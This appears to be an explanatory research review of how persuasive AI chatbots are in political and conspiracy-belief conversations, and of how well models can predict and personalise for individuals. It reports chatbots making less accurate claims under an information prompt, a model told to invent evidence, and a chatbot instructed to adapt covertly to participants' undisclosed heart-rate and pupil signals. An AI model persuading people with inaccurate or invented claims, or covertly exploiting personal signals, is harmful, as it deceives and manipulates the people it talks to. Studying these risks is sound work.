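In relative terms, personal data made the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. A persuader without data could produce the same total change in opinion by talking to 105 people instead of 100. This gain may be worthwhile for a campaign that has already paid for the data, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that small effects can matter at scale.

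### What made more difference

The same experiments measured several other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward model, chatbots trained by the researchers | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
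| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Reward model, chatbots trained by developers | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |

The two releases of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between them to post-training, which is the training a developer does after a model's initial training on a large body of text. Compute is the amount of calculation used in that initial training. The information prompt told the chatbot to use facts and evidence, and to lead with findings the person was unlikely to know. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with a basic prompt that said only to be as persuasive as possible.

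According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Comparing these figures directly with the 5% for personal data would exaggerate the difference, because 51% is the best case for post-training, while 5% is an average over every method of personalization. The 51% matches the smaller Llama model's improvement from 5.93 to 8.97 points when the researchers added a reward model. The estimates in the table allow a fairer comparison, and personal data still rank near the bottom.

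The ranking is less clear, however, for the chatbots that developers had trained. Across the six estimates, personal data added an average of 0.48 points, close to the 0.63 points from a reward model. More compute had no reliable benefit for these chatbots either (0.32 points, interval −1.18 to 1.85). A campaign using a commercial chatbot would therefore have gained clearly more from the information prompt or a better release of the model than from personal data, but the other methods would not necessarily have added more than personal data did.

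Hackenburg and colleagues think these changes worked mainly by adding information to the conversation. In the third study, chatbots made an average of 21.8 fact-checkable claims with the information prompt, compared with 4.3 with the basic prompt. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, personal data added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. The comparison is rough because strategies that produce more claims also differ in other ways.

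One of the eight strategies was a kind of psychological targeting. It told the chatbot to find out which moral values mattered to the person and present the policy in terms of those values. It did 0.78 points worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the strategy may work better for human persuaders, for example if people see an AI as less empathetic.

The extra information was often less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. But false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. The researchers told a large Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive, and it persuaded people no better than with the ordinary information prompt.

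### Combining everything

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of a chatbot that used the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal data. They trained a statistical model to predict which conditions would be most persuasive, making each conversation's prediction from data that excluded it. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured their actual effect on opinion, which averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all the persuasive conversations in the analysis. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, the average effect was 26.1 points.

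Personalization can explain only a small part of this increase. About half of the conversations already used personal data, so personalizing the rest would add about 0.2 of the 6.5 extra points if the average gain applied. Even with the largest estimate in the table, 0.94 points, it would add about 0.5 points.

Personal data might help more when combined with the other changes. The closest test is the final row of the third study, where fairly strong chatbots also had a reward model. Personal data added an estimated 0.35 points there, with an upper limit of about 1. Most of the increase to 15.9 points must therefore have come from changes that don't require knowing anything about the listener in advance.

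### What the small gain says about people

Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the result as evidence for theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways and against theories in which they respond very differently. This fits the parallel movement in the experiments on presidential advertisements. But the gain may also have been small because the chatbots used the personal data poorly or because of the reward model's narrow choice of replies.

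The data were fairly shallow, with no personality scores, financial records, browsing history or past conversations. But they included people's own reasons for their opinions, which made them more relevant than the data in many earlier experiments. Teeny and Matz's objection to simple demographic facts therefore applies less to this study.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were not representative of the UK population. Weighting the sample by age, sex and education made little difference to the results for model size. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that effects in paid samples correlate strongly with those in representative ones, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the exact number of points. Attention may be a bigger problem, because people outside a study may not want a nine-minute political argument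 with a chatbot. Participants received their fee after two turns, though most stayed longer.

The personalization results come from single conversations, with opinions measured immediately afterwards. A system that talked to the same person for months could collect far more data and learn which of its arguments had worked. All the issues were political, so the results may not apply to advice or advertising.

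### Newer models and later tests

The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025, and chatbots without personal data have continued to perform well since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. In the first of its two experiments, conversations with chatbots raised the share of Americans who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a human-made video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer comparison favours the chatbots partly because a conversation takes longer than a video of 30 to 60 seconds.

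Chen and colleagues also found that the information prompt wasn't reliably better than a plain one. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but the GPT models substantially less so. With GPT-4.1, for example, the average effect across the two issues fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The ranking of methods in the *Science* paper may therefore change between model generations, and so could the value of personal data.

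*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied personalization in an experiment with 407 people. An AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendations in a fictional scenario that participants had no prior opinions about. Relating the argument to a person's interests and background made the assistant less persuasive, and so did a warmer tone, but each reduced persuasion less, or increased it, when combined with the other. By contrast, personal context helped in *Annie, Are You Okay?*. Both experiments concerned advice, so they don't show whether the gain from personalization in political conversations has grown.

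A better method of personalization might also make chatbots more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred replies from models fine-tuned on users' preferences over those from models given personal information in the prompt. Most of the personalized conversations in the *Science* experiments relied on the prompt alone. But people can prefer a reply without being more persuaded by it.

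*Ψ-Bench* (2026), an automated test of persuasion, found a significant advantage for models that could see a client's full profile. Another language model scores the dialogue, so the test doesn't measure whether a real person changed their mind. The benchmark's profiles may also reveal much more about a client than a survey reveals about a voter, whose reactions depend on many things the survey didn't cover.

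## Adapting to the listener during a conversation

A persuader with no prior information about someone can still learn from what that person says. All the chatbots in the *Science* experiments could do this, including those without personal data. To test whether conversation persuaded people more than writing, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking with the model. The messages moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and conversations with the same models moved it 2.94 and 3.60 points more than the messages did. The paper reports these increases as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. By contrast, the short conversations that Argyle and colleagues tested had no clear advantage over a written message.

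The extra effect of conversation is about seven or eight times the 0.43 points added by supplying personal data. If most of that extra effect came from adapting to the listener, the 0.43 points would greatly understate the importance of personalization, because the chatbots in the comparison group were already personalizing their replies. But conversation may also persuade more because it takes longer than a short message, can include more facts and requires the listener to take part.

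### What a persuader can pick up

Suppose a chatbot argues for closing a high street to cars, and a resident replies that her father can't walk far. No demographic profile contains that reason, but the chatbot can respond to it by describing exemptions for disabled drivers. If she objects that councils always withdraw such exemptions, it can admit the risk and suggest a way to guarantee them. If she mentions a similar scheme in the next town, it can skip the basic explanation and discuss the results there. If her replies become short and irritable, it can soften its tone.

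Each of these clues raises *r*, the accuracy of the persuader's predictions in the formula for choosing among messages. Her replies also show whether the last argument worked, so the chatbot can drop it if it didn't.

Finding out about a listener takes time that the persuader could spend arguing. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about a person's experiences and listens without judging, was one of the eight strategies in the *Science* experiments, and it did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Listening didn't clearly help human persuaders either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, but the persuaders chose their own approach, so the two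 sets may differ in other ways.

### More facts or better-chosen facts

The main alternative to adaptation as an explanation for persuasion is the amount of information provided. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of fact-checkable claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among chatbots that developers had trained.

But extra claims probably can't explain the whole advantage of conversation over a written message. At the earlier rate of 0.30 points per claim, a conversation would need about 10 more claims than the message to account for GPT-4o's advantage and 12 more to account for GPT-4.5's. The average persuasive conversation contained only 5.6 claims. This calculation is rough because the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 conversations may have contained more claims than average.

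The reward model, which could favour replies that suited what the listener had just said, also increased persuasion by more than its extra claims can easily explain. It made the chatbots that the researchers had trained 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points at the same rate. The remaining 2 points could come from replies that suited the listener better, or from replies that would have worked better on anyone.

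The experiment with expert persuaders tested the importance of information by making the AI's replies shorter and slower. They normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. In the constrained version, they averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, similar to the replies of elite human debaters. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive. Its 4.1-point advantage over coached debaters fell to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect.

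This is good evidence that the AI's advantage over people depends on how much it can write, but weaker evidence against adaptation, because an AI with only 55 words also has less room to answer an objection. On a 0 to 100 scale, participants rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned. But they also felt about 7 points less understood.

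The number of claims doesn't fully explain the debaters' persuasiveness either. Coaching raised their average by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase to about 4.6. They therefore matched the constrained AI with fewer than half as many claims. They may have been better at choosing the right claim for the listener, or argued well in ways that the number of claims doesn't measure.

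*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a long list may make the case look strong, or more claims may raise the chance that the listener is receptive to one of them. If the third reason is right, making more claims can substitute for knowing the listener. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of being one that would change a particular person's mind. A persuader who knew which claim would work would need only one, while a persuader who didn't know would have a 46% chance of including at least one that works with 12 claims, and an 85% chance with 37.

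This could explain why personal data added so little in long conversations, where the chatbot could try many arguments. It also suggests that personal data should help more when the persuader can make only one or two arguments. The experiments with GPT-4's written messages found no such benefit, but they couldn't rule out a small one.

### Answering people's own reasons for a conspiracy theory

Adaptation should matter most when people hold the same belief for different reasons. One person may believe that NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave, and another because astronauts would have had to pass through radiation belts. An article about the flag gives the second person little reason to reconsider. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) suggests that earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories failed partly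 for this reason.

American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100. The model then received each person's rating and reasons, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversation lasted three rounds and about eight minutes. People in the control group talked to the same model about an unrelated topic.

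Belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27.4% of people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was only about 6 points among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview, but it was still statistically significant.

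These effects are large, but the control group heard no argument against the theory, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from answering each person's own reasons. Participants in the first study also became less convinced of conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed, by about 3 points on average. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the theory discussed, but a good standard rebuttal might also have mainly reduced belief in the theory it addressed.

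The effect also lasted. Costello and colleagues found no significant change in belief between the end of the conversation and a survey two months later. Conversations about politics had less durable effects. In the *Science* experiments, only 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study with expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months. Perhaps a change of mind lasts longer when a persuader has addressed the person's own evidence. But people also keep hearing both sides of political issues, which could weaken the effect of any conversation.

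### Taking the conversations apart

*Just the facts* describes an experiment with eight versions and 1,297 participants that tested which features of these conversations were necessary. The conversations still reduced belief when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, and when the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. They also worked when the AI gave short explanations, which suggests that a few relevant facts can be enough.

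The effect disappeared only when researchers told the AI to persuade people without counterevidence. So sympathy and clever rhetoric couldn't replace evidence. The paper concludes that the conversations work mainly through factual counterarguments that address people's specific reasons. Pennycook likewise says in an MIT Sloan article that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". But removing the counterevidence also removed its fit with people's reasons, so this result can't show whether the fit was necessary. To test that, researchers would need to give some people evidence that counters the same theory equally well but doesn't address their own reasons for believing it.

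One experiment came closer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports on 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some thought his supporters had staged it, and others that it was an inside job. Those who discussed their theory with a language model for five turns became 0.38 standard deviations less convinced than a comparison group. That group combined people who had read a fact sheet about the event with people who had talked about something irrelevant, so the figure doesn't show how far the conversation outdid the fact sheet. Even a clear advantage over the fact sheet could come from the extra time and detail.

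Researchers have also tested whether people listen to the chatbot because it is a machine and therefore seems impartial. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite seeming like AI. The content of the replies is therefore a more likely explanation, but that content includes both the facts and how well they fit the listener.

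### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* describes a more direct test of adaptation, using signals from the listener's body. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

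Before they knew about the sensing, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had their signals. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 of a point further towards its position with the signals than without them (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). This would be 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, which is more than the total effect of an average chatbot conversation without personal data in the *Science* experiments. The confidence interval on that scale is about 1 to 18 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

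The signals may not have caused the effect, because the researchers added or removed them together with the instructions to adapt. In a pilot test, judges saw signs that replies were adapting to the person's emotions 99.6% of the time when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, 15.1% of the time with the instruction alone and 2.8% of the time with the signals alone. The model therefore rarely adapted visibly without the signals, but the instruction could still have made its arguments more persuasive to anyone.

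The transcripts show one such possibility. With sensing on, an average of 68% of the chatbot's replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. The chatbot may have been more persuasive with sensing on because it made more statements and asked fewer questions. A fairer comparison would give the model the same instructions in both conditions but sometimes feed it another person's heart rate and pupil size.

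Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after the researchers told them about the sensing, and the advantage of sensing in those ratings fell to 0.33 points. The effect of sensing on their opinions did not clearly change. The researchers always told them halfway through the session, so tiredness or growing familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

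A chatbot that talks to the same person every day can also adapt to what it learned on previous days. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the person's previous conversations. Another received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and personality, and a third had no personal information.

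The study tested whether personalization affected closeness to the chatbot, over-reliance on it, sharing of personal information, comfort with asking for advice, and regret. It did not test attempts to change opinions, so it can't show whether memory makes a chatbot more persuasive. The outcome closest to persuasion was how willing people said they were to take the chatbot's advice. The table compares each personalized version with the version that had no personal information.

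| Outcome | Chatbot with memories | Chatbot with survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take advice on the first day | Lower | Lower |
| Growth in that willingness over five days | No clear difference | Faster |
| Pieces of personal information shared | Rose faster | No clear difference |
| Plausible suggestions accepted in a final task | More | No clear difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted in that task | No clear difference | No clear difference |
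| Closeness to the chatbot | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Regret about sharing information or decisions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice afterwards | No clear difference | Higher |

Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but on the first day it made them less willing to take advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. The memory group's chatbot had no personal information yet, only instructions to personalize, so those instructions probably caused the drop. They may also have caused much of the drop in the survey group. The reported rates of change imply that the survey group had made up about half of its shortfall by the fifth day.

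Memory may be more useful for collecting information than for using it immediately. People told the chatbot with memories more about themselves as the days went on, which would give a persuader a better model of the user. They also accepted more of its plausible suggestions in the final task, which asked for unusual uses of a household object. But both results came from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of outcomes tested, so either could be due to chance.

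### Replaying a conversation to someone else

None of these experiments separates the effect of a conversation's fit to the listener from the effects of its length, its facts and the listener's participation. Researchers could do this by replaying a conversation to a different person. Suppose a chatbot talks to one person who thinks NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave, and to another who thinks so because of the radiation astronauts would have faced. The researchers then recruit more people who give one of these two reasons and randomly assign each to read one of the transcripts at the pace of the original conversation.

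Everyone who reads the flag transcript gets the same facts in the same words. If people who mentioned the flag are persuaded more by that transcript, and people who mentioned radiation are persuaded more by the other one, the match between transcript and reader must matter. Both groups need to read both transcripts because one group may be easier to persuade.

As with the matched advertisements, one transcript might work best on both groups, so the researchers should also compare fitted transcripts with the best single one. Comparing a well-fitting replay with a live conversation would show how much more persuaded people are when they take part and the chatbot responds to their exact words.

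Letting people type their own replies and then showing them answers meant for someone else would be a mistake, because the answers would often make no sense. The live conversation would then look better just because it avoided the confusion.

The experiment would be large but feasible. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's earlier opinions, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. The conversations already exist, and Costello and colleagues have put them online.

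## How well a machine can model one person

To fit an argument to a listener, a persuader has to predict which argument will work on that person. Researchers have tested three abilities that are easy to confuse: inferring a person's traits, predicting her answers to questions, and predicting which message will move her most. Only the third produces a gain from personalization. A program might correctly infer that a woman is introverted and predict that she would rate a congestion charge at 30 out of 100, yet be unable to predict whether an argument about clean air or one about shorter journeys would move her more.

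### Inferring traits

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared a computer model's judgments of personality with those of people's friends, using 86,220 volunteers who had taken a 100-item personality test. The model predicted the volunteers' scores from their Facebook likes, and friends filled in a questionnaire about them. The correlation with the volunteers' own scores was 0.56 for the model and 0.49 for the friends. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that only spouses came close to matching the computer.

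The computer's lead over friends is fairly small. If scores follow a normal distribution, the computer's correlation of 0.56 puts about 69% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with about 66% for the friends' correlation of 0.49. But the computer's judgments were also better than the friends' at predicting outcomes such as substance use and physical health, so they reflected more than how people fill in a personality test.

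Language models can infer traits from what people write, with mixed results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer a personality questionnaire as a particular person would, given text by that person. Many models' answers stayed close to the population average or to the models' own defaults. Clear signs of individual prediction appeared only for some models and traits, most convincingly with GPT-4. Because most people are near the average, a model can keep its average error low by guessing that everyone is, but such guesses are useless for personalization.

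A model can simulate a person more accurately when it has richer material about them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and views. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each person. The political party the model inferred from the interviews had a correlation of 0.96 with the party people reported, the same as the correlation between people's own reports on two occasions. Its estimates of their personality traits were off by an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale, or 0.47 if it also had their answers to a survey. Guessing the average for everyone gives an error of 0.65, and people who retook the test two weeks later differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30.

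Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 for personality, but this isn't comparable to the 0.56 from Facebook likes because it was calculated across the five trait scores within each person. Many people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, for example, so a model can do well by predicting a typical profile for everybody. Given only people's demographics, Claude still reached a correlation of 0.73, although its average error was no lower than if it had guessed the average.

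Even an accurate trait estimate may be of little use to a persuader. Suppose extraversion correlates at 0.2 with how much better a lively advertisement works than a calm one on a given person. A model whose estimates correlate at 0.56 with people's actual extraversion would predict that difference with a correlation of 0.56 × 0.2, or about 0.11. This is the *r* in the formula for choosing among messages. A perfect personality test would raise it only to 0.2.

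### Predicting a person's answers

A "digital twin" is a simulation of one real person, meant to answer new questions as that person would. Park and colleagues tested their twins on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They withheld the answer to each question and removed questions that the interview had covered in nearly the same words.

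When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. If someone says she has "some" confidence in the press one week and "hardly any" the next, a model's prediction can't match both answers. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by the participants' own consistency and call the result normalized accuracy. The table shows the results both ways. The last column places each method on a scale from 0% (the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer) to 100% (the participants' own consistency).

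| What the model used | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Progress from common answer to own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics, including politics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, with extra training | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

Normalized accuracy is easy to misread. The demographic simulation scored 76% but did barely better than giving everybody the same answer. The best-known figure from this project is 85%, from an earlier version of the paper. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was also normalized, and that simulations based only on demographics scored about 70%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 72%, or 88% after normalizing, for another set of digital twins, built from surveys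 of 2,058 people.

A person's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy either. If someone gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, two of her answers will match in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy will be 118% (80/68).

The model in the last row of the table, which is smaller than Claude, had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. A model trained the same way but given only demographics reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on detailed personal information. But a persuader may not need a full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

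Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average, but it helped the demographic simulations about as much as the ones with interviews and surveys. The newer model therefore seems better at guessing what people say in general, but not clearly better at drawing conclusions from personal details.

Other tests have found almost no benefit from detailed profiles. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) scored the accuracy of predictions by how close they came to people's real responses. Twins with full profiles scored 0.748, twins with only demographics scored 0.746, and random guessing scored 0.629. The likely reason for the conflict is that these twins had to predict responses unlike those in their profiles, while Park and colleagues mostly used people's views and circumstances to predict other views and circumstances. Park and colleagues' own results fit this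 explanation. In games where participants divided real money, interviews and surveys did not improve on demographics, and no prompt-based simulation predicted people's choices clearly better than guessing the average.

Park and colleagues compared the simulations with participants' own later answers, not with predictions by friends or spouses, so their results can't show whether a machine predicts someone's opinions better than the people who know her do. Park and two co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

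### A good prediction of answers can be a bad prediction of effects

Suppose people rate a policy at 60 on average if they see no message and at 63 if they see one, so the effect is 3 points. A model that predicts 50 and 53 is off by 10 points on both ratings but gets the effect exactly right. A model that predicts 61 and 60 is much closer on the ratings but wrongly predicts that the message lowers them by 1 point.

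Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in real data. They had three small language models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who took part in an experiment testing 11 messages and exercises about climate change. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' predictions of individual responses were off by 24 to 26 points, only slightly worse than simple regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, accuracy on responses barely predicted accuracy on effects (a rank correlation of 0.10).

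Making simulated responses more accurate could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar respondents, the predicted responses became more accurate overall, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine tests. A campaign that chose the simulation that best reproduced voters' opinions might therefore choose a bad one for testing messages. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones may do better.

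The simulations by Park and colleagues provide a partial check with a much stronger model. Their participants took part in five psychology experiments on subjects such as blame and trust. Given the participants' interviews and survey answers, Claude predicted well which experiments had larger effects (a correlation of 0.92), but it typically overestimated the size of the effects about fivefold.

Personalization depends on how effects differ between people, which the simulations predicted poorly. Park and colleagues made 30 comparisons of effects between groups, such as liberals and conservatives or men and women. Claude's predicted differences correlated with the real ones at only 0.26. Claude predicted 12 clear differences, 11 of which did not appear among the participants. A persuader who relied on these predictions would often have tailored messages to differences that probably didn't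 exist.

The participants themselves showed only two clear differences, about as many as chance would produce. Some real differences may have been too small to detect, which would also lower the correlation. A model trained on other participants' results in the same experiments did better, at 0.43, and did not exaggerate the differences. This approach is more promising for a persuader, but it requires running the experiment on many people first.

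### Predicting which argument will convince someone

In the study by Rescala and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted which side voters would favour after a debate with 44% accuracy. It did almost as well, at 43%, when it predicted the positions voters held before the debate, without seeing the debate itself. The crowdworkers' accuracy was also nearly the same on both tasks. Both GPT-4 and the crowdworkers seem to have been guessing what a voter with a given profile already thought, rather than using the debate.

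A conventional machine learning model trained on other voters' demographics and their views on 48 issues predicted voters' pre-debate positions much better, with 55% accuracy. Combining the predictions of several language models raised accuracy on post-debate positions to 46.9%, significantly better than the crowdworkers. Machines can therefore beat strangers at guessing a person's position. Rescala and colleagues did not test how well machines or crowdworkers could predict a change of mind.

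A newer study, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), does use changes of mind. It draws on 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta, which the post's writer gives to a reply that changed their view. Eight language models read the post with one reply at a time and judged whether that reply would change the writer's view.

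GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, was right about 59% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, the worst, about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, whereas the writers were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced something new. The models also agreed with one another much more than with the writers, so using several of them would probably not correct the mistake.

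Even the 59% may be weak evidence of modelling individuals. Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to succeed, and a model can learn that without any information about the writer. Each reply also had only one intended reader, so the data can't show whether it would have worked better on someone else. Chen, Chen and Li did not ask other people to make the same judgments, so it is unclear whether humans would do better.

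Knowing a person's earlier ratings improved predictions in a study of messages about quitting smoking. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data on 301 young smokers who each rated ten messages. Given a smoker's profile and seven of their ratings, the best models predicted the other three exactly in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the question. No model exceeded 39% without the earlier ratings.

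This may be the most encouraging result for personalization here, but some of the improvement could come from learning how generously each person rates. Han and colleagues point out that people use rating scales differently, and a smoker who has called seven messages "very good" will probably say the same of the eighth. Knowing that she gives high marks makes her ratings easier to predict but doesn't help anyone decide which message to send her. A better test would be whether the model can correctly rank the three remaining messages for each person. The ratings also measured how helpful the messages seemed, not whether anyone smoked less.

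### Why individual effects are so hard to learn

A message's effect on one person is their opinion after reading it minus the opinion they would have had at that moment without reading it. Nobody can observe both opinions, and a control group can be used to estimate the missing one only as an average across many people, not for that individual.

Asking a person's opinion before and after a message gives a noisy estimate of its effect on them. Suppose the true effects of a message vary between people with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each person's ratings also vary randomly between occasions with a standard deviation of 10 points. The random part of the change between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, much larger than the variation in true effects. Even perfect predictions of the true effects would correlate with the measured changes at only 0.21. Predictions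 that correlated with the true effects at 0.3 would correlate with the measured changes at about 0.06, so the model that made them could easily look worthless. Averaged over 1,000 people, the same noise has a standard deviation of less than half a point, which is why researchers can measure average effects much more accurately than individual ones.

Normalizing can't fully solve this problem. Researchers can measure how consistently someone answers a survey question by asking it again, but they can't repeat a first attempt to persuade her. They could test her with many messages on different topics and look for patterns, such as a tendency to respond to statistics, but those patterns might not hold for the next topic.

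The available training data also show only how people responded to the message they received. Suppose a charity has always sent older donors letters about its history and younger donors letters about emergencies. It can't tell from its records whether older donors would give more in response to an emergency letter. If it assigned the letters at random, a model could learn which one works better for each age group. But predicting how one donor would respond to the other letter would still require assuming that the donor would respond as similar donors did. If the charity knows only donors' ages, the model can learn only what people of the same age have in common. The personalized reward model in the *Science* experiments had the same limitation, since each training conversation showed how a listener responded to what the chatbot said, not to what it could have said instead.

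Researchers can still test a user model without observing a message's effect on any one person. They can run a randomized experiment, as Tappin and colleagues did, to compare the messages the model chooses with the best generic message. The main obstacle is the number of people required. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for earlier opinions, researchers need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.43-point gain.

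## Whether small gains reflect weak user models or a real limit

Even a trial large enough to measure a 0.43-point gain precisely would not show why personal data added so little to the chatbots' persuasiveness. People may hardly differ in what persuades them, or the chatbots may have been bad at working out how they differ. A better user model would help only in the second case.

Researchers disagree about why the gains are small. Hackenburg and colleagues think weak user models are the more likely explanation. Hackenburg and Margetts had earlier described their null result as a possible "lower bound" on what language models could do with personal data, since later models or methods might do better. Dalmiere and colleagues write of a consensus on the "decisive role" of personalization. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings conflicting, which is more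 accurate than describing a consensus.

### What a better user model could add

With eight messages to choose from, the formula gives a gain of 0.43 points if *s* (how much people's responses vary) is 1 point and *r* (how well the user model predicts them) is 0.3. It gives the same gain if *s* is 0.3 points and *r* is 1. A perfect user model would raise the gain to 1.42 points in the first case, but no model could raise it in the second because *r* is already 1.

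The gain from a perfect user model is the measured gain divided by *r*, however many messages there are. The table applies this formula to the chatbot experiments, where conversations without personal data moved opinion by 8.5 points.

| Accuracy of the user model (*r*) | Variation that would produce a 0.43-point gain (*s*) | Gain from a perfect user model | Increase over the generic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
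| 0.1 | 3.0 points | 4.3 points | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 8% |
| 1 | 0.3 points | 0.43 points | 5% |

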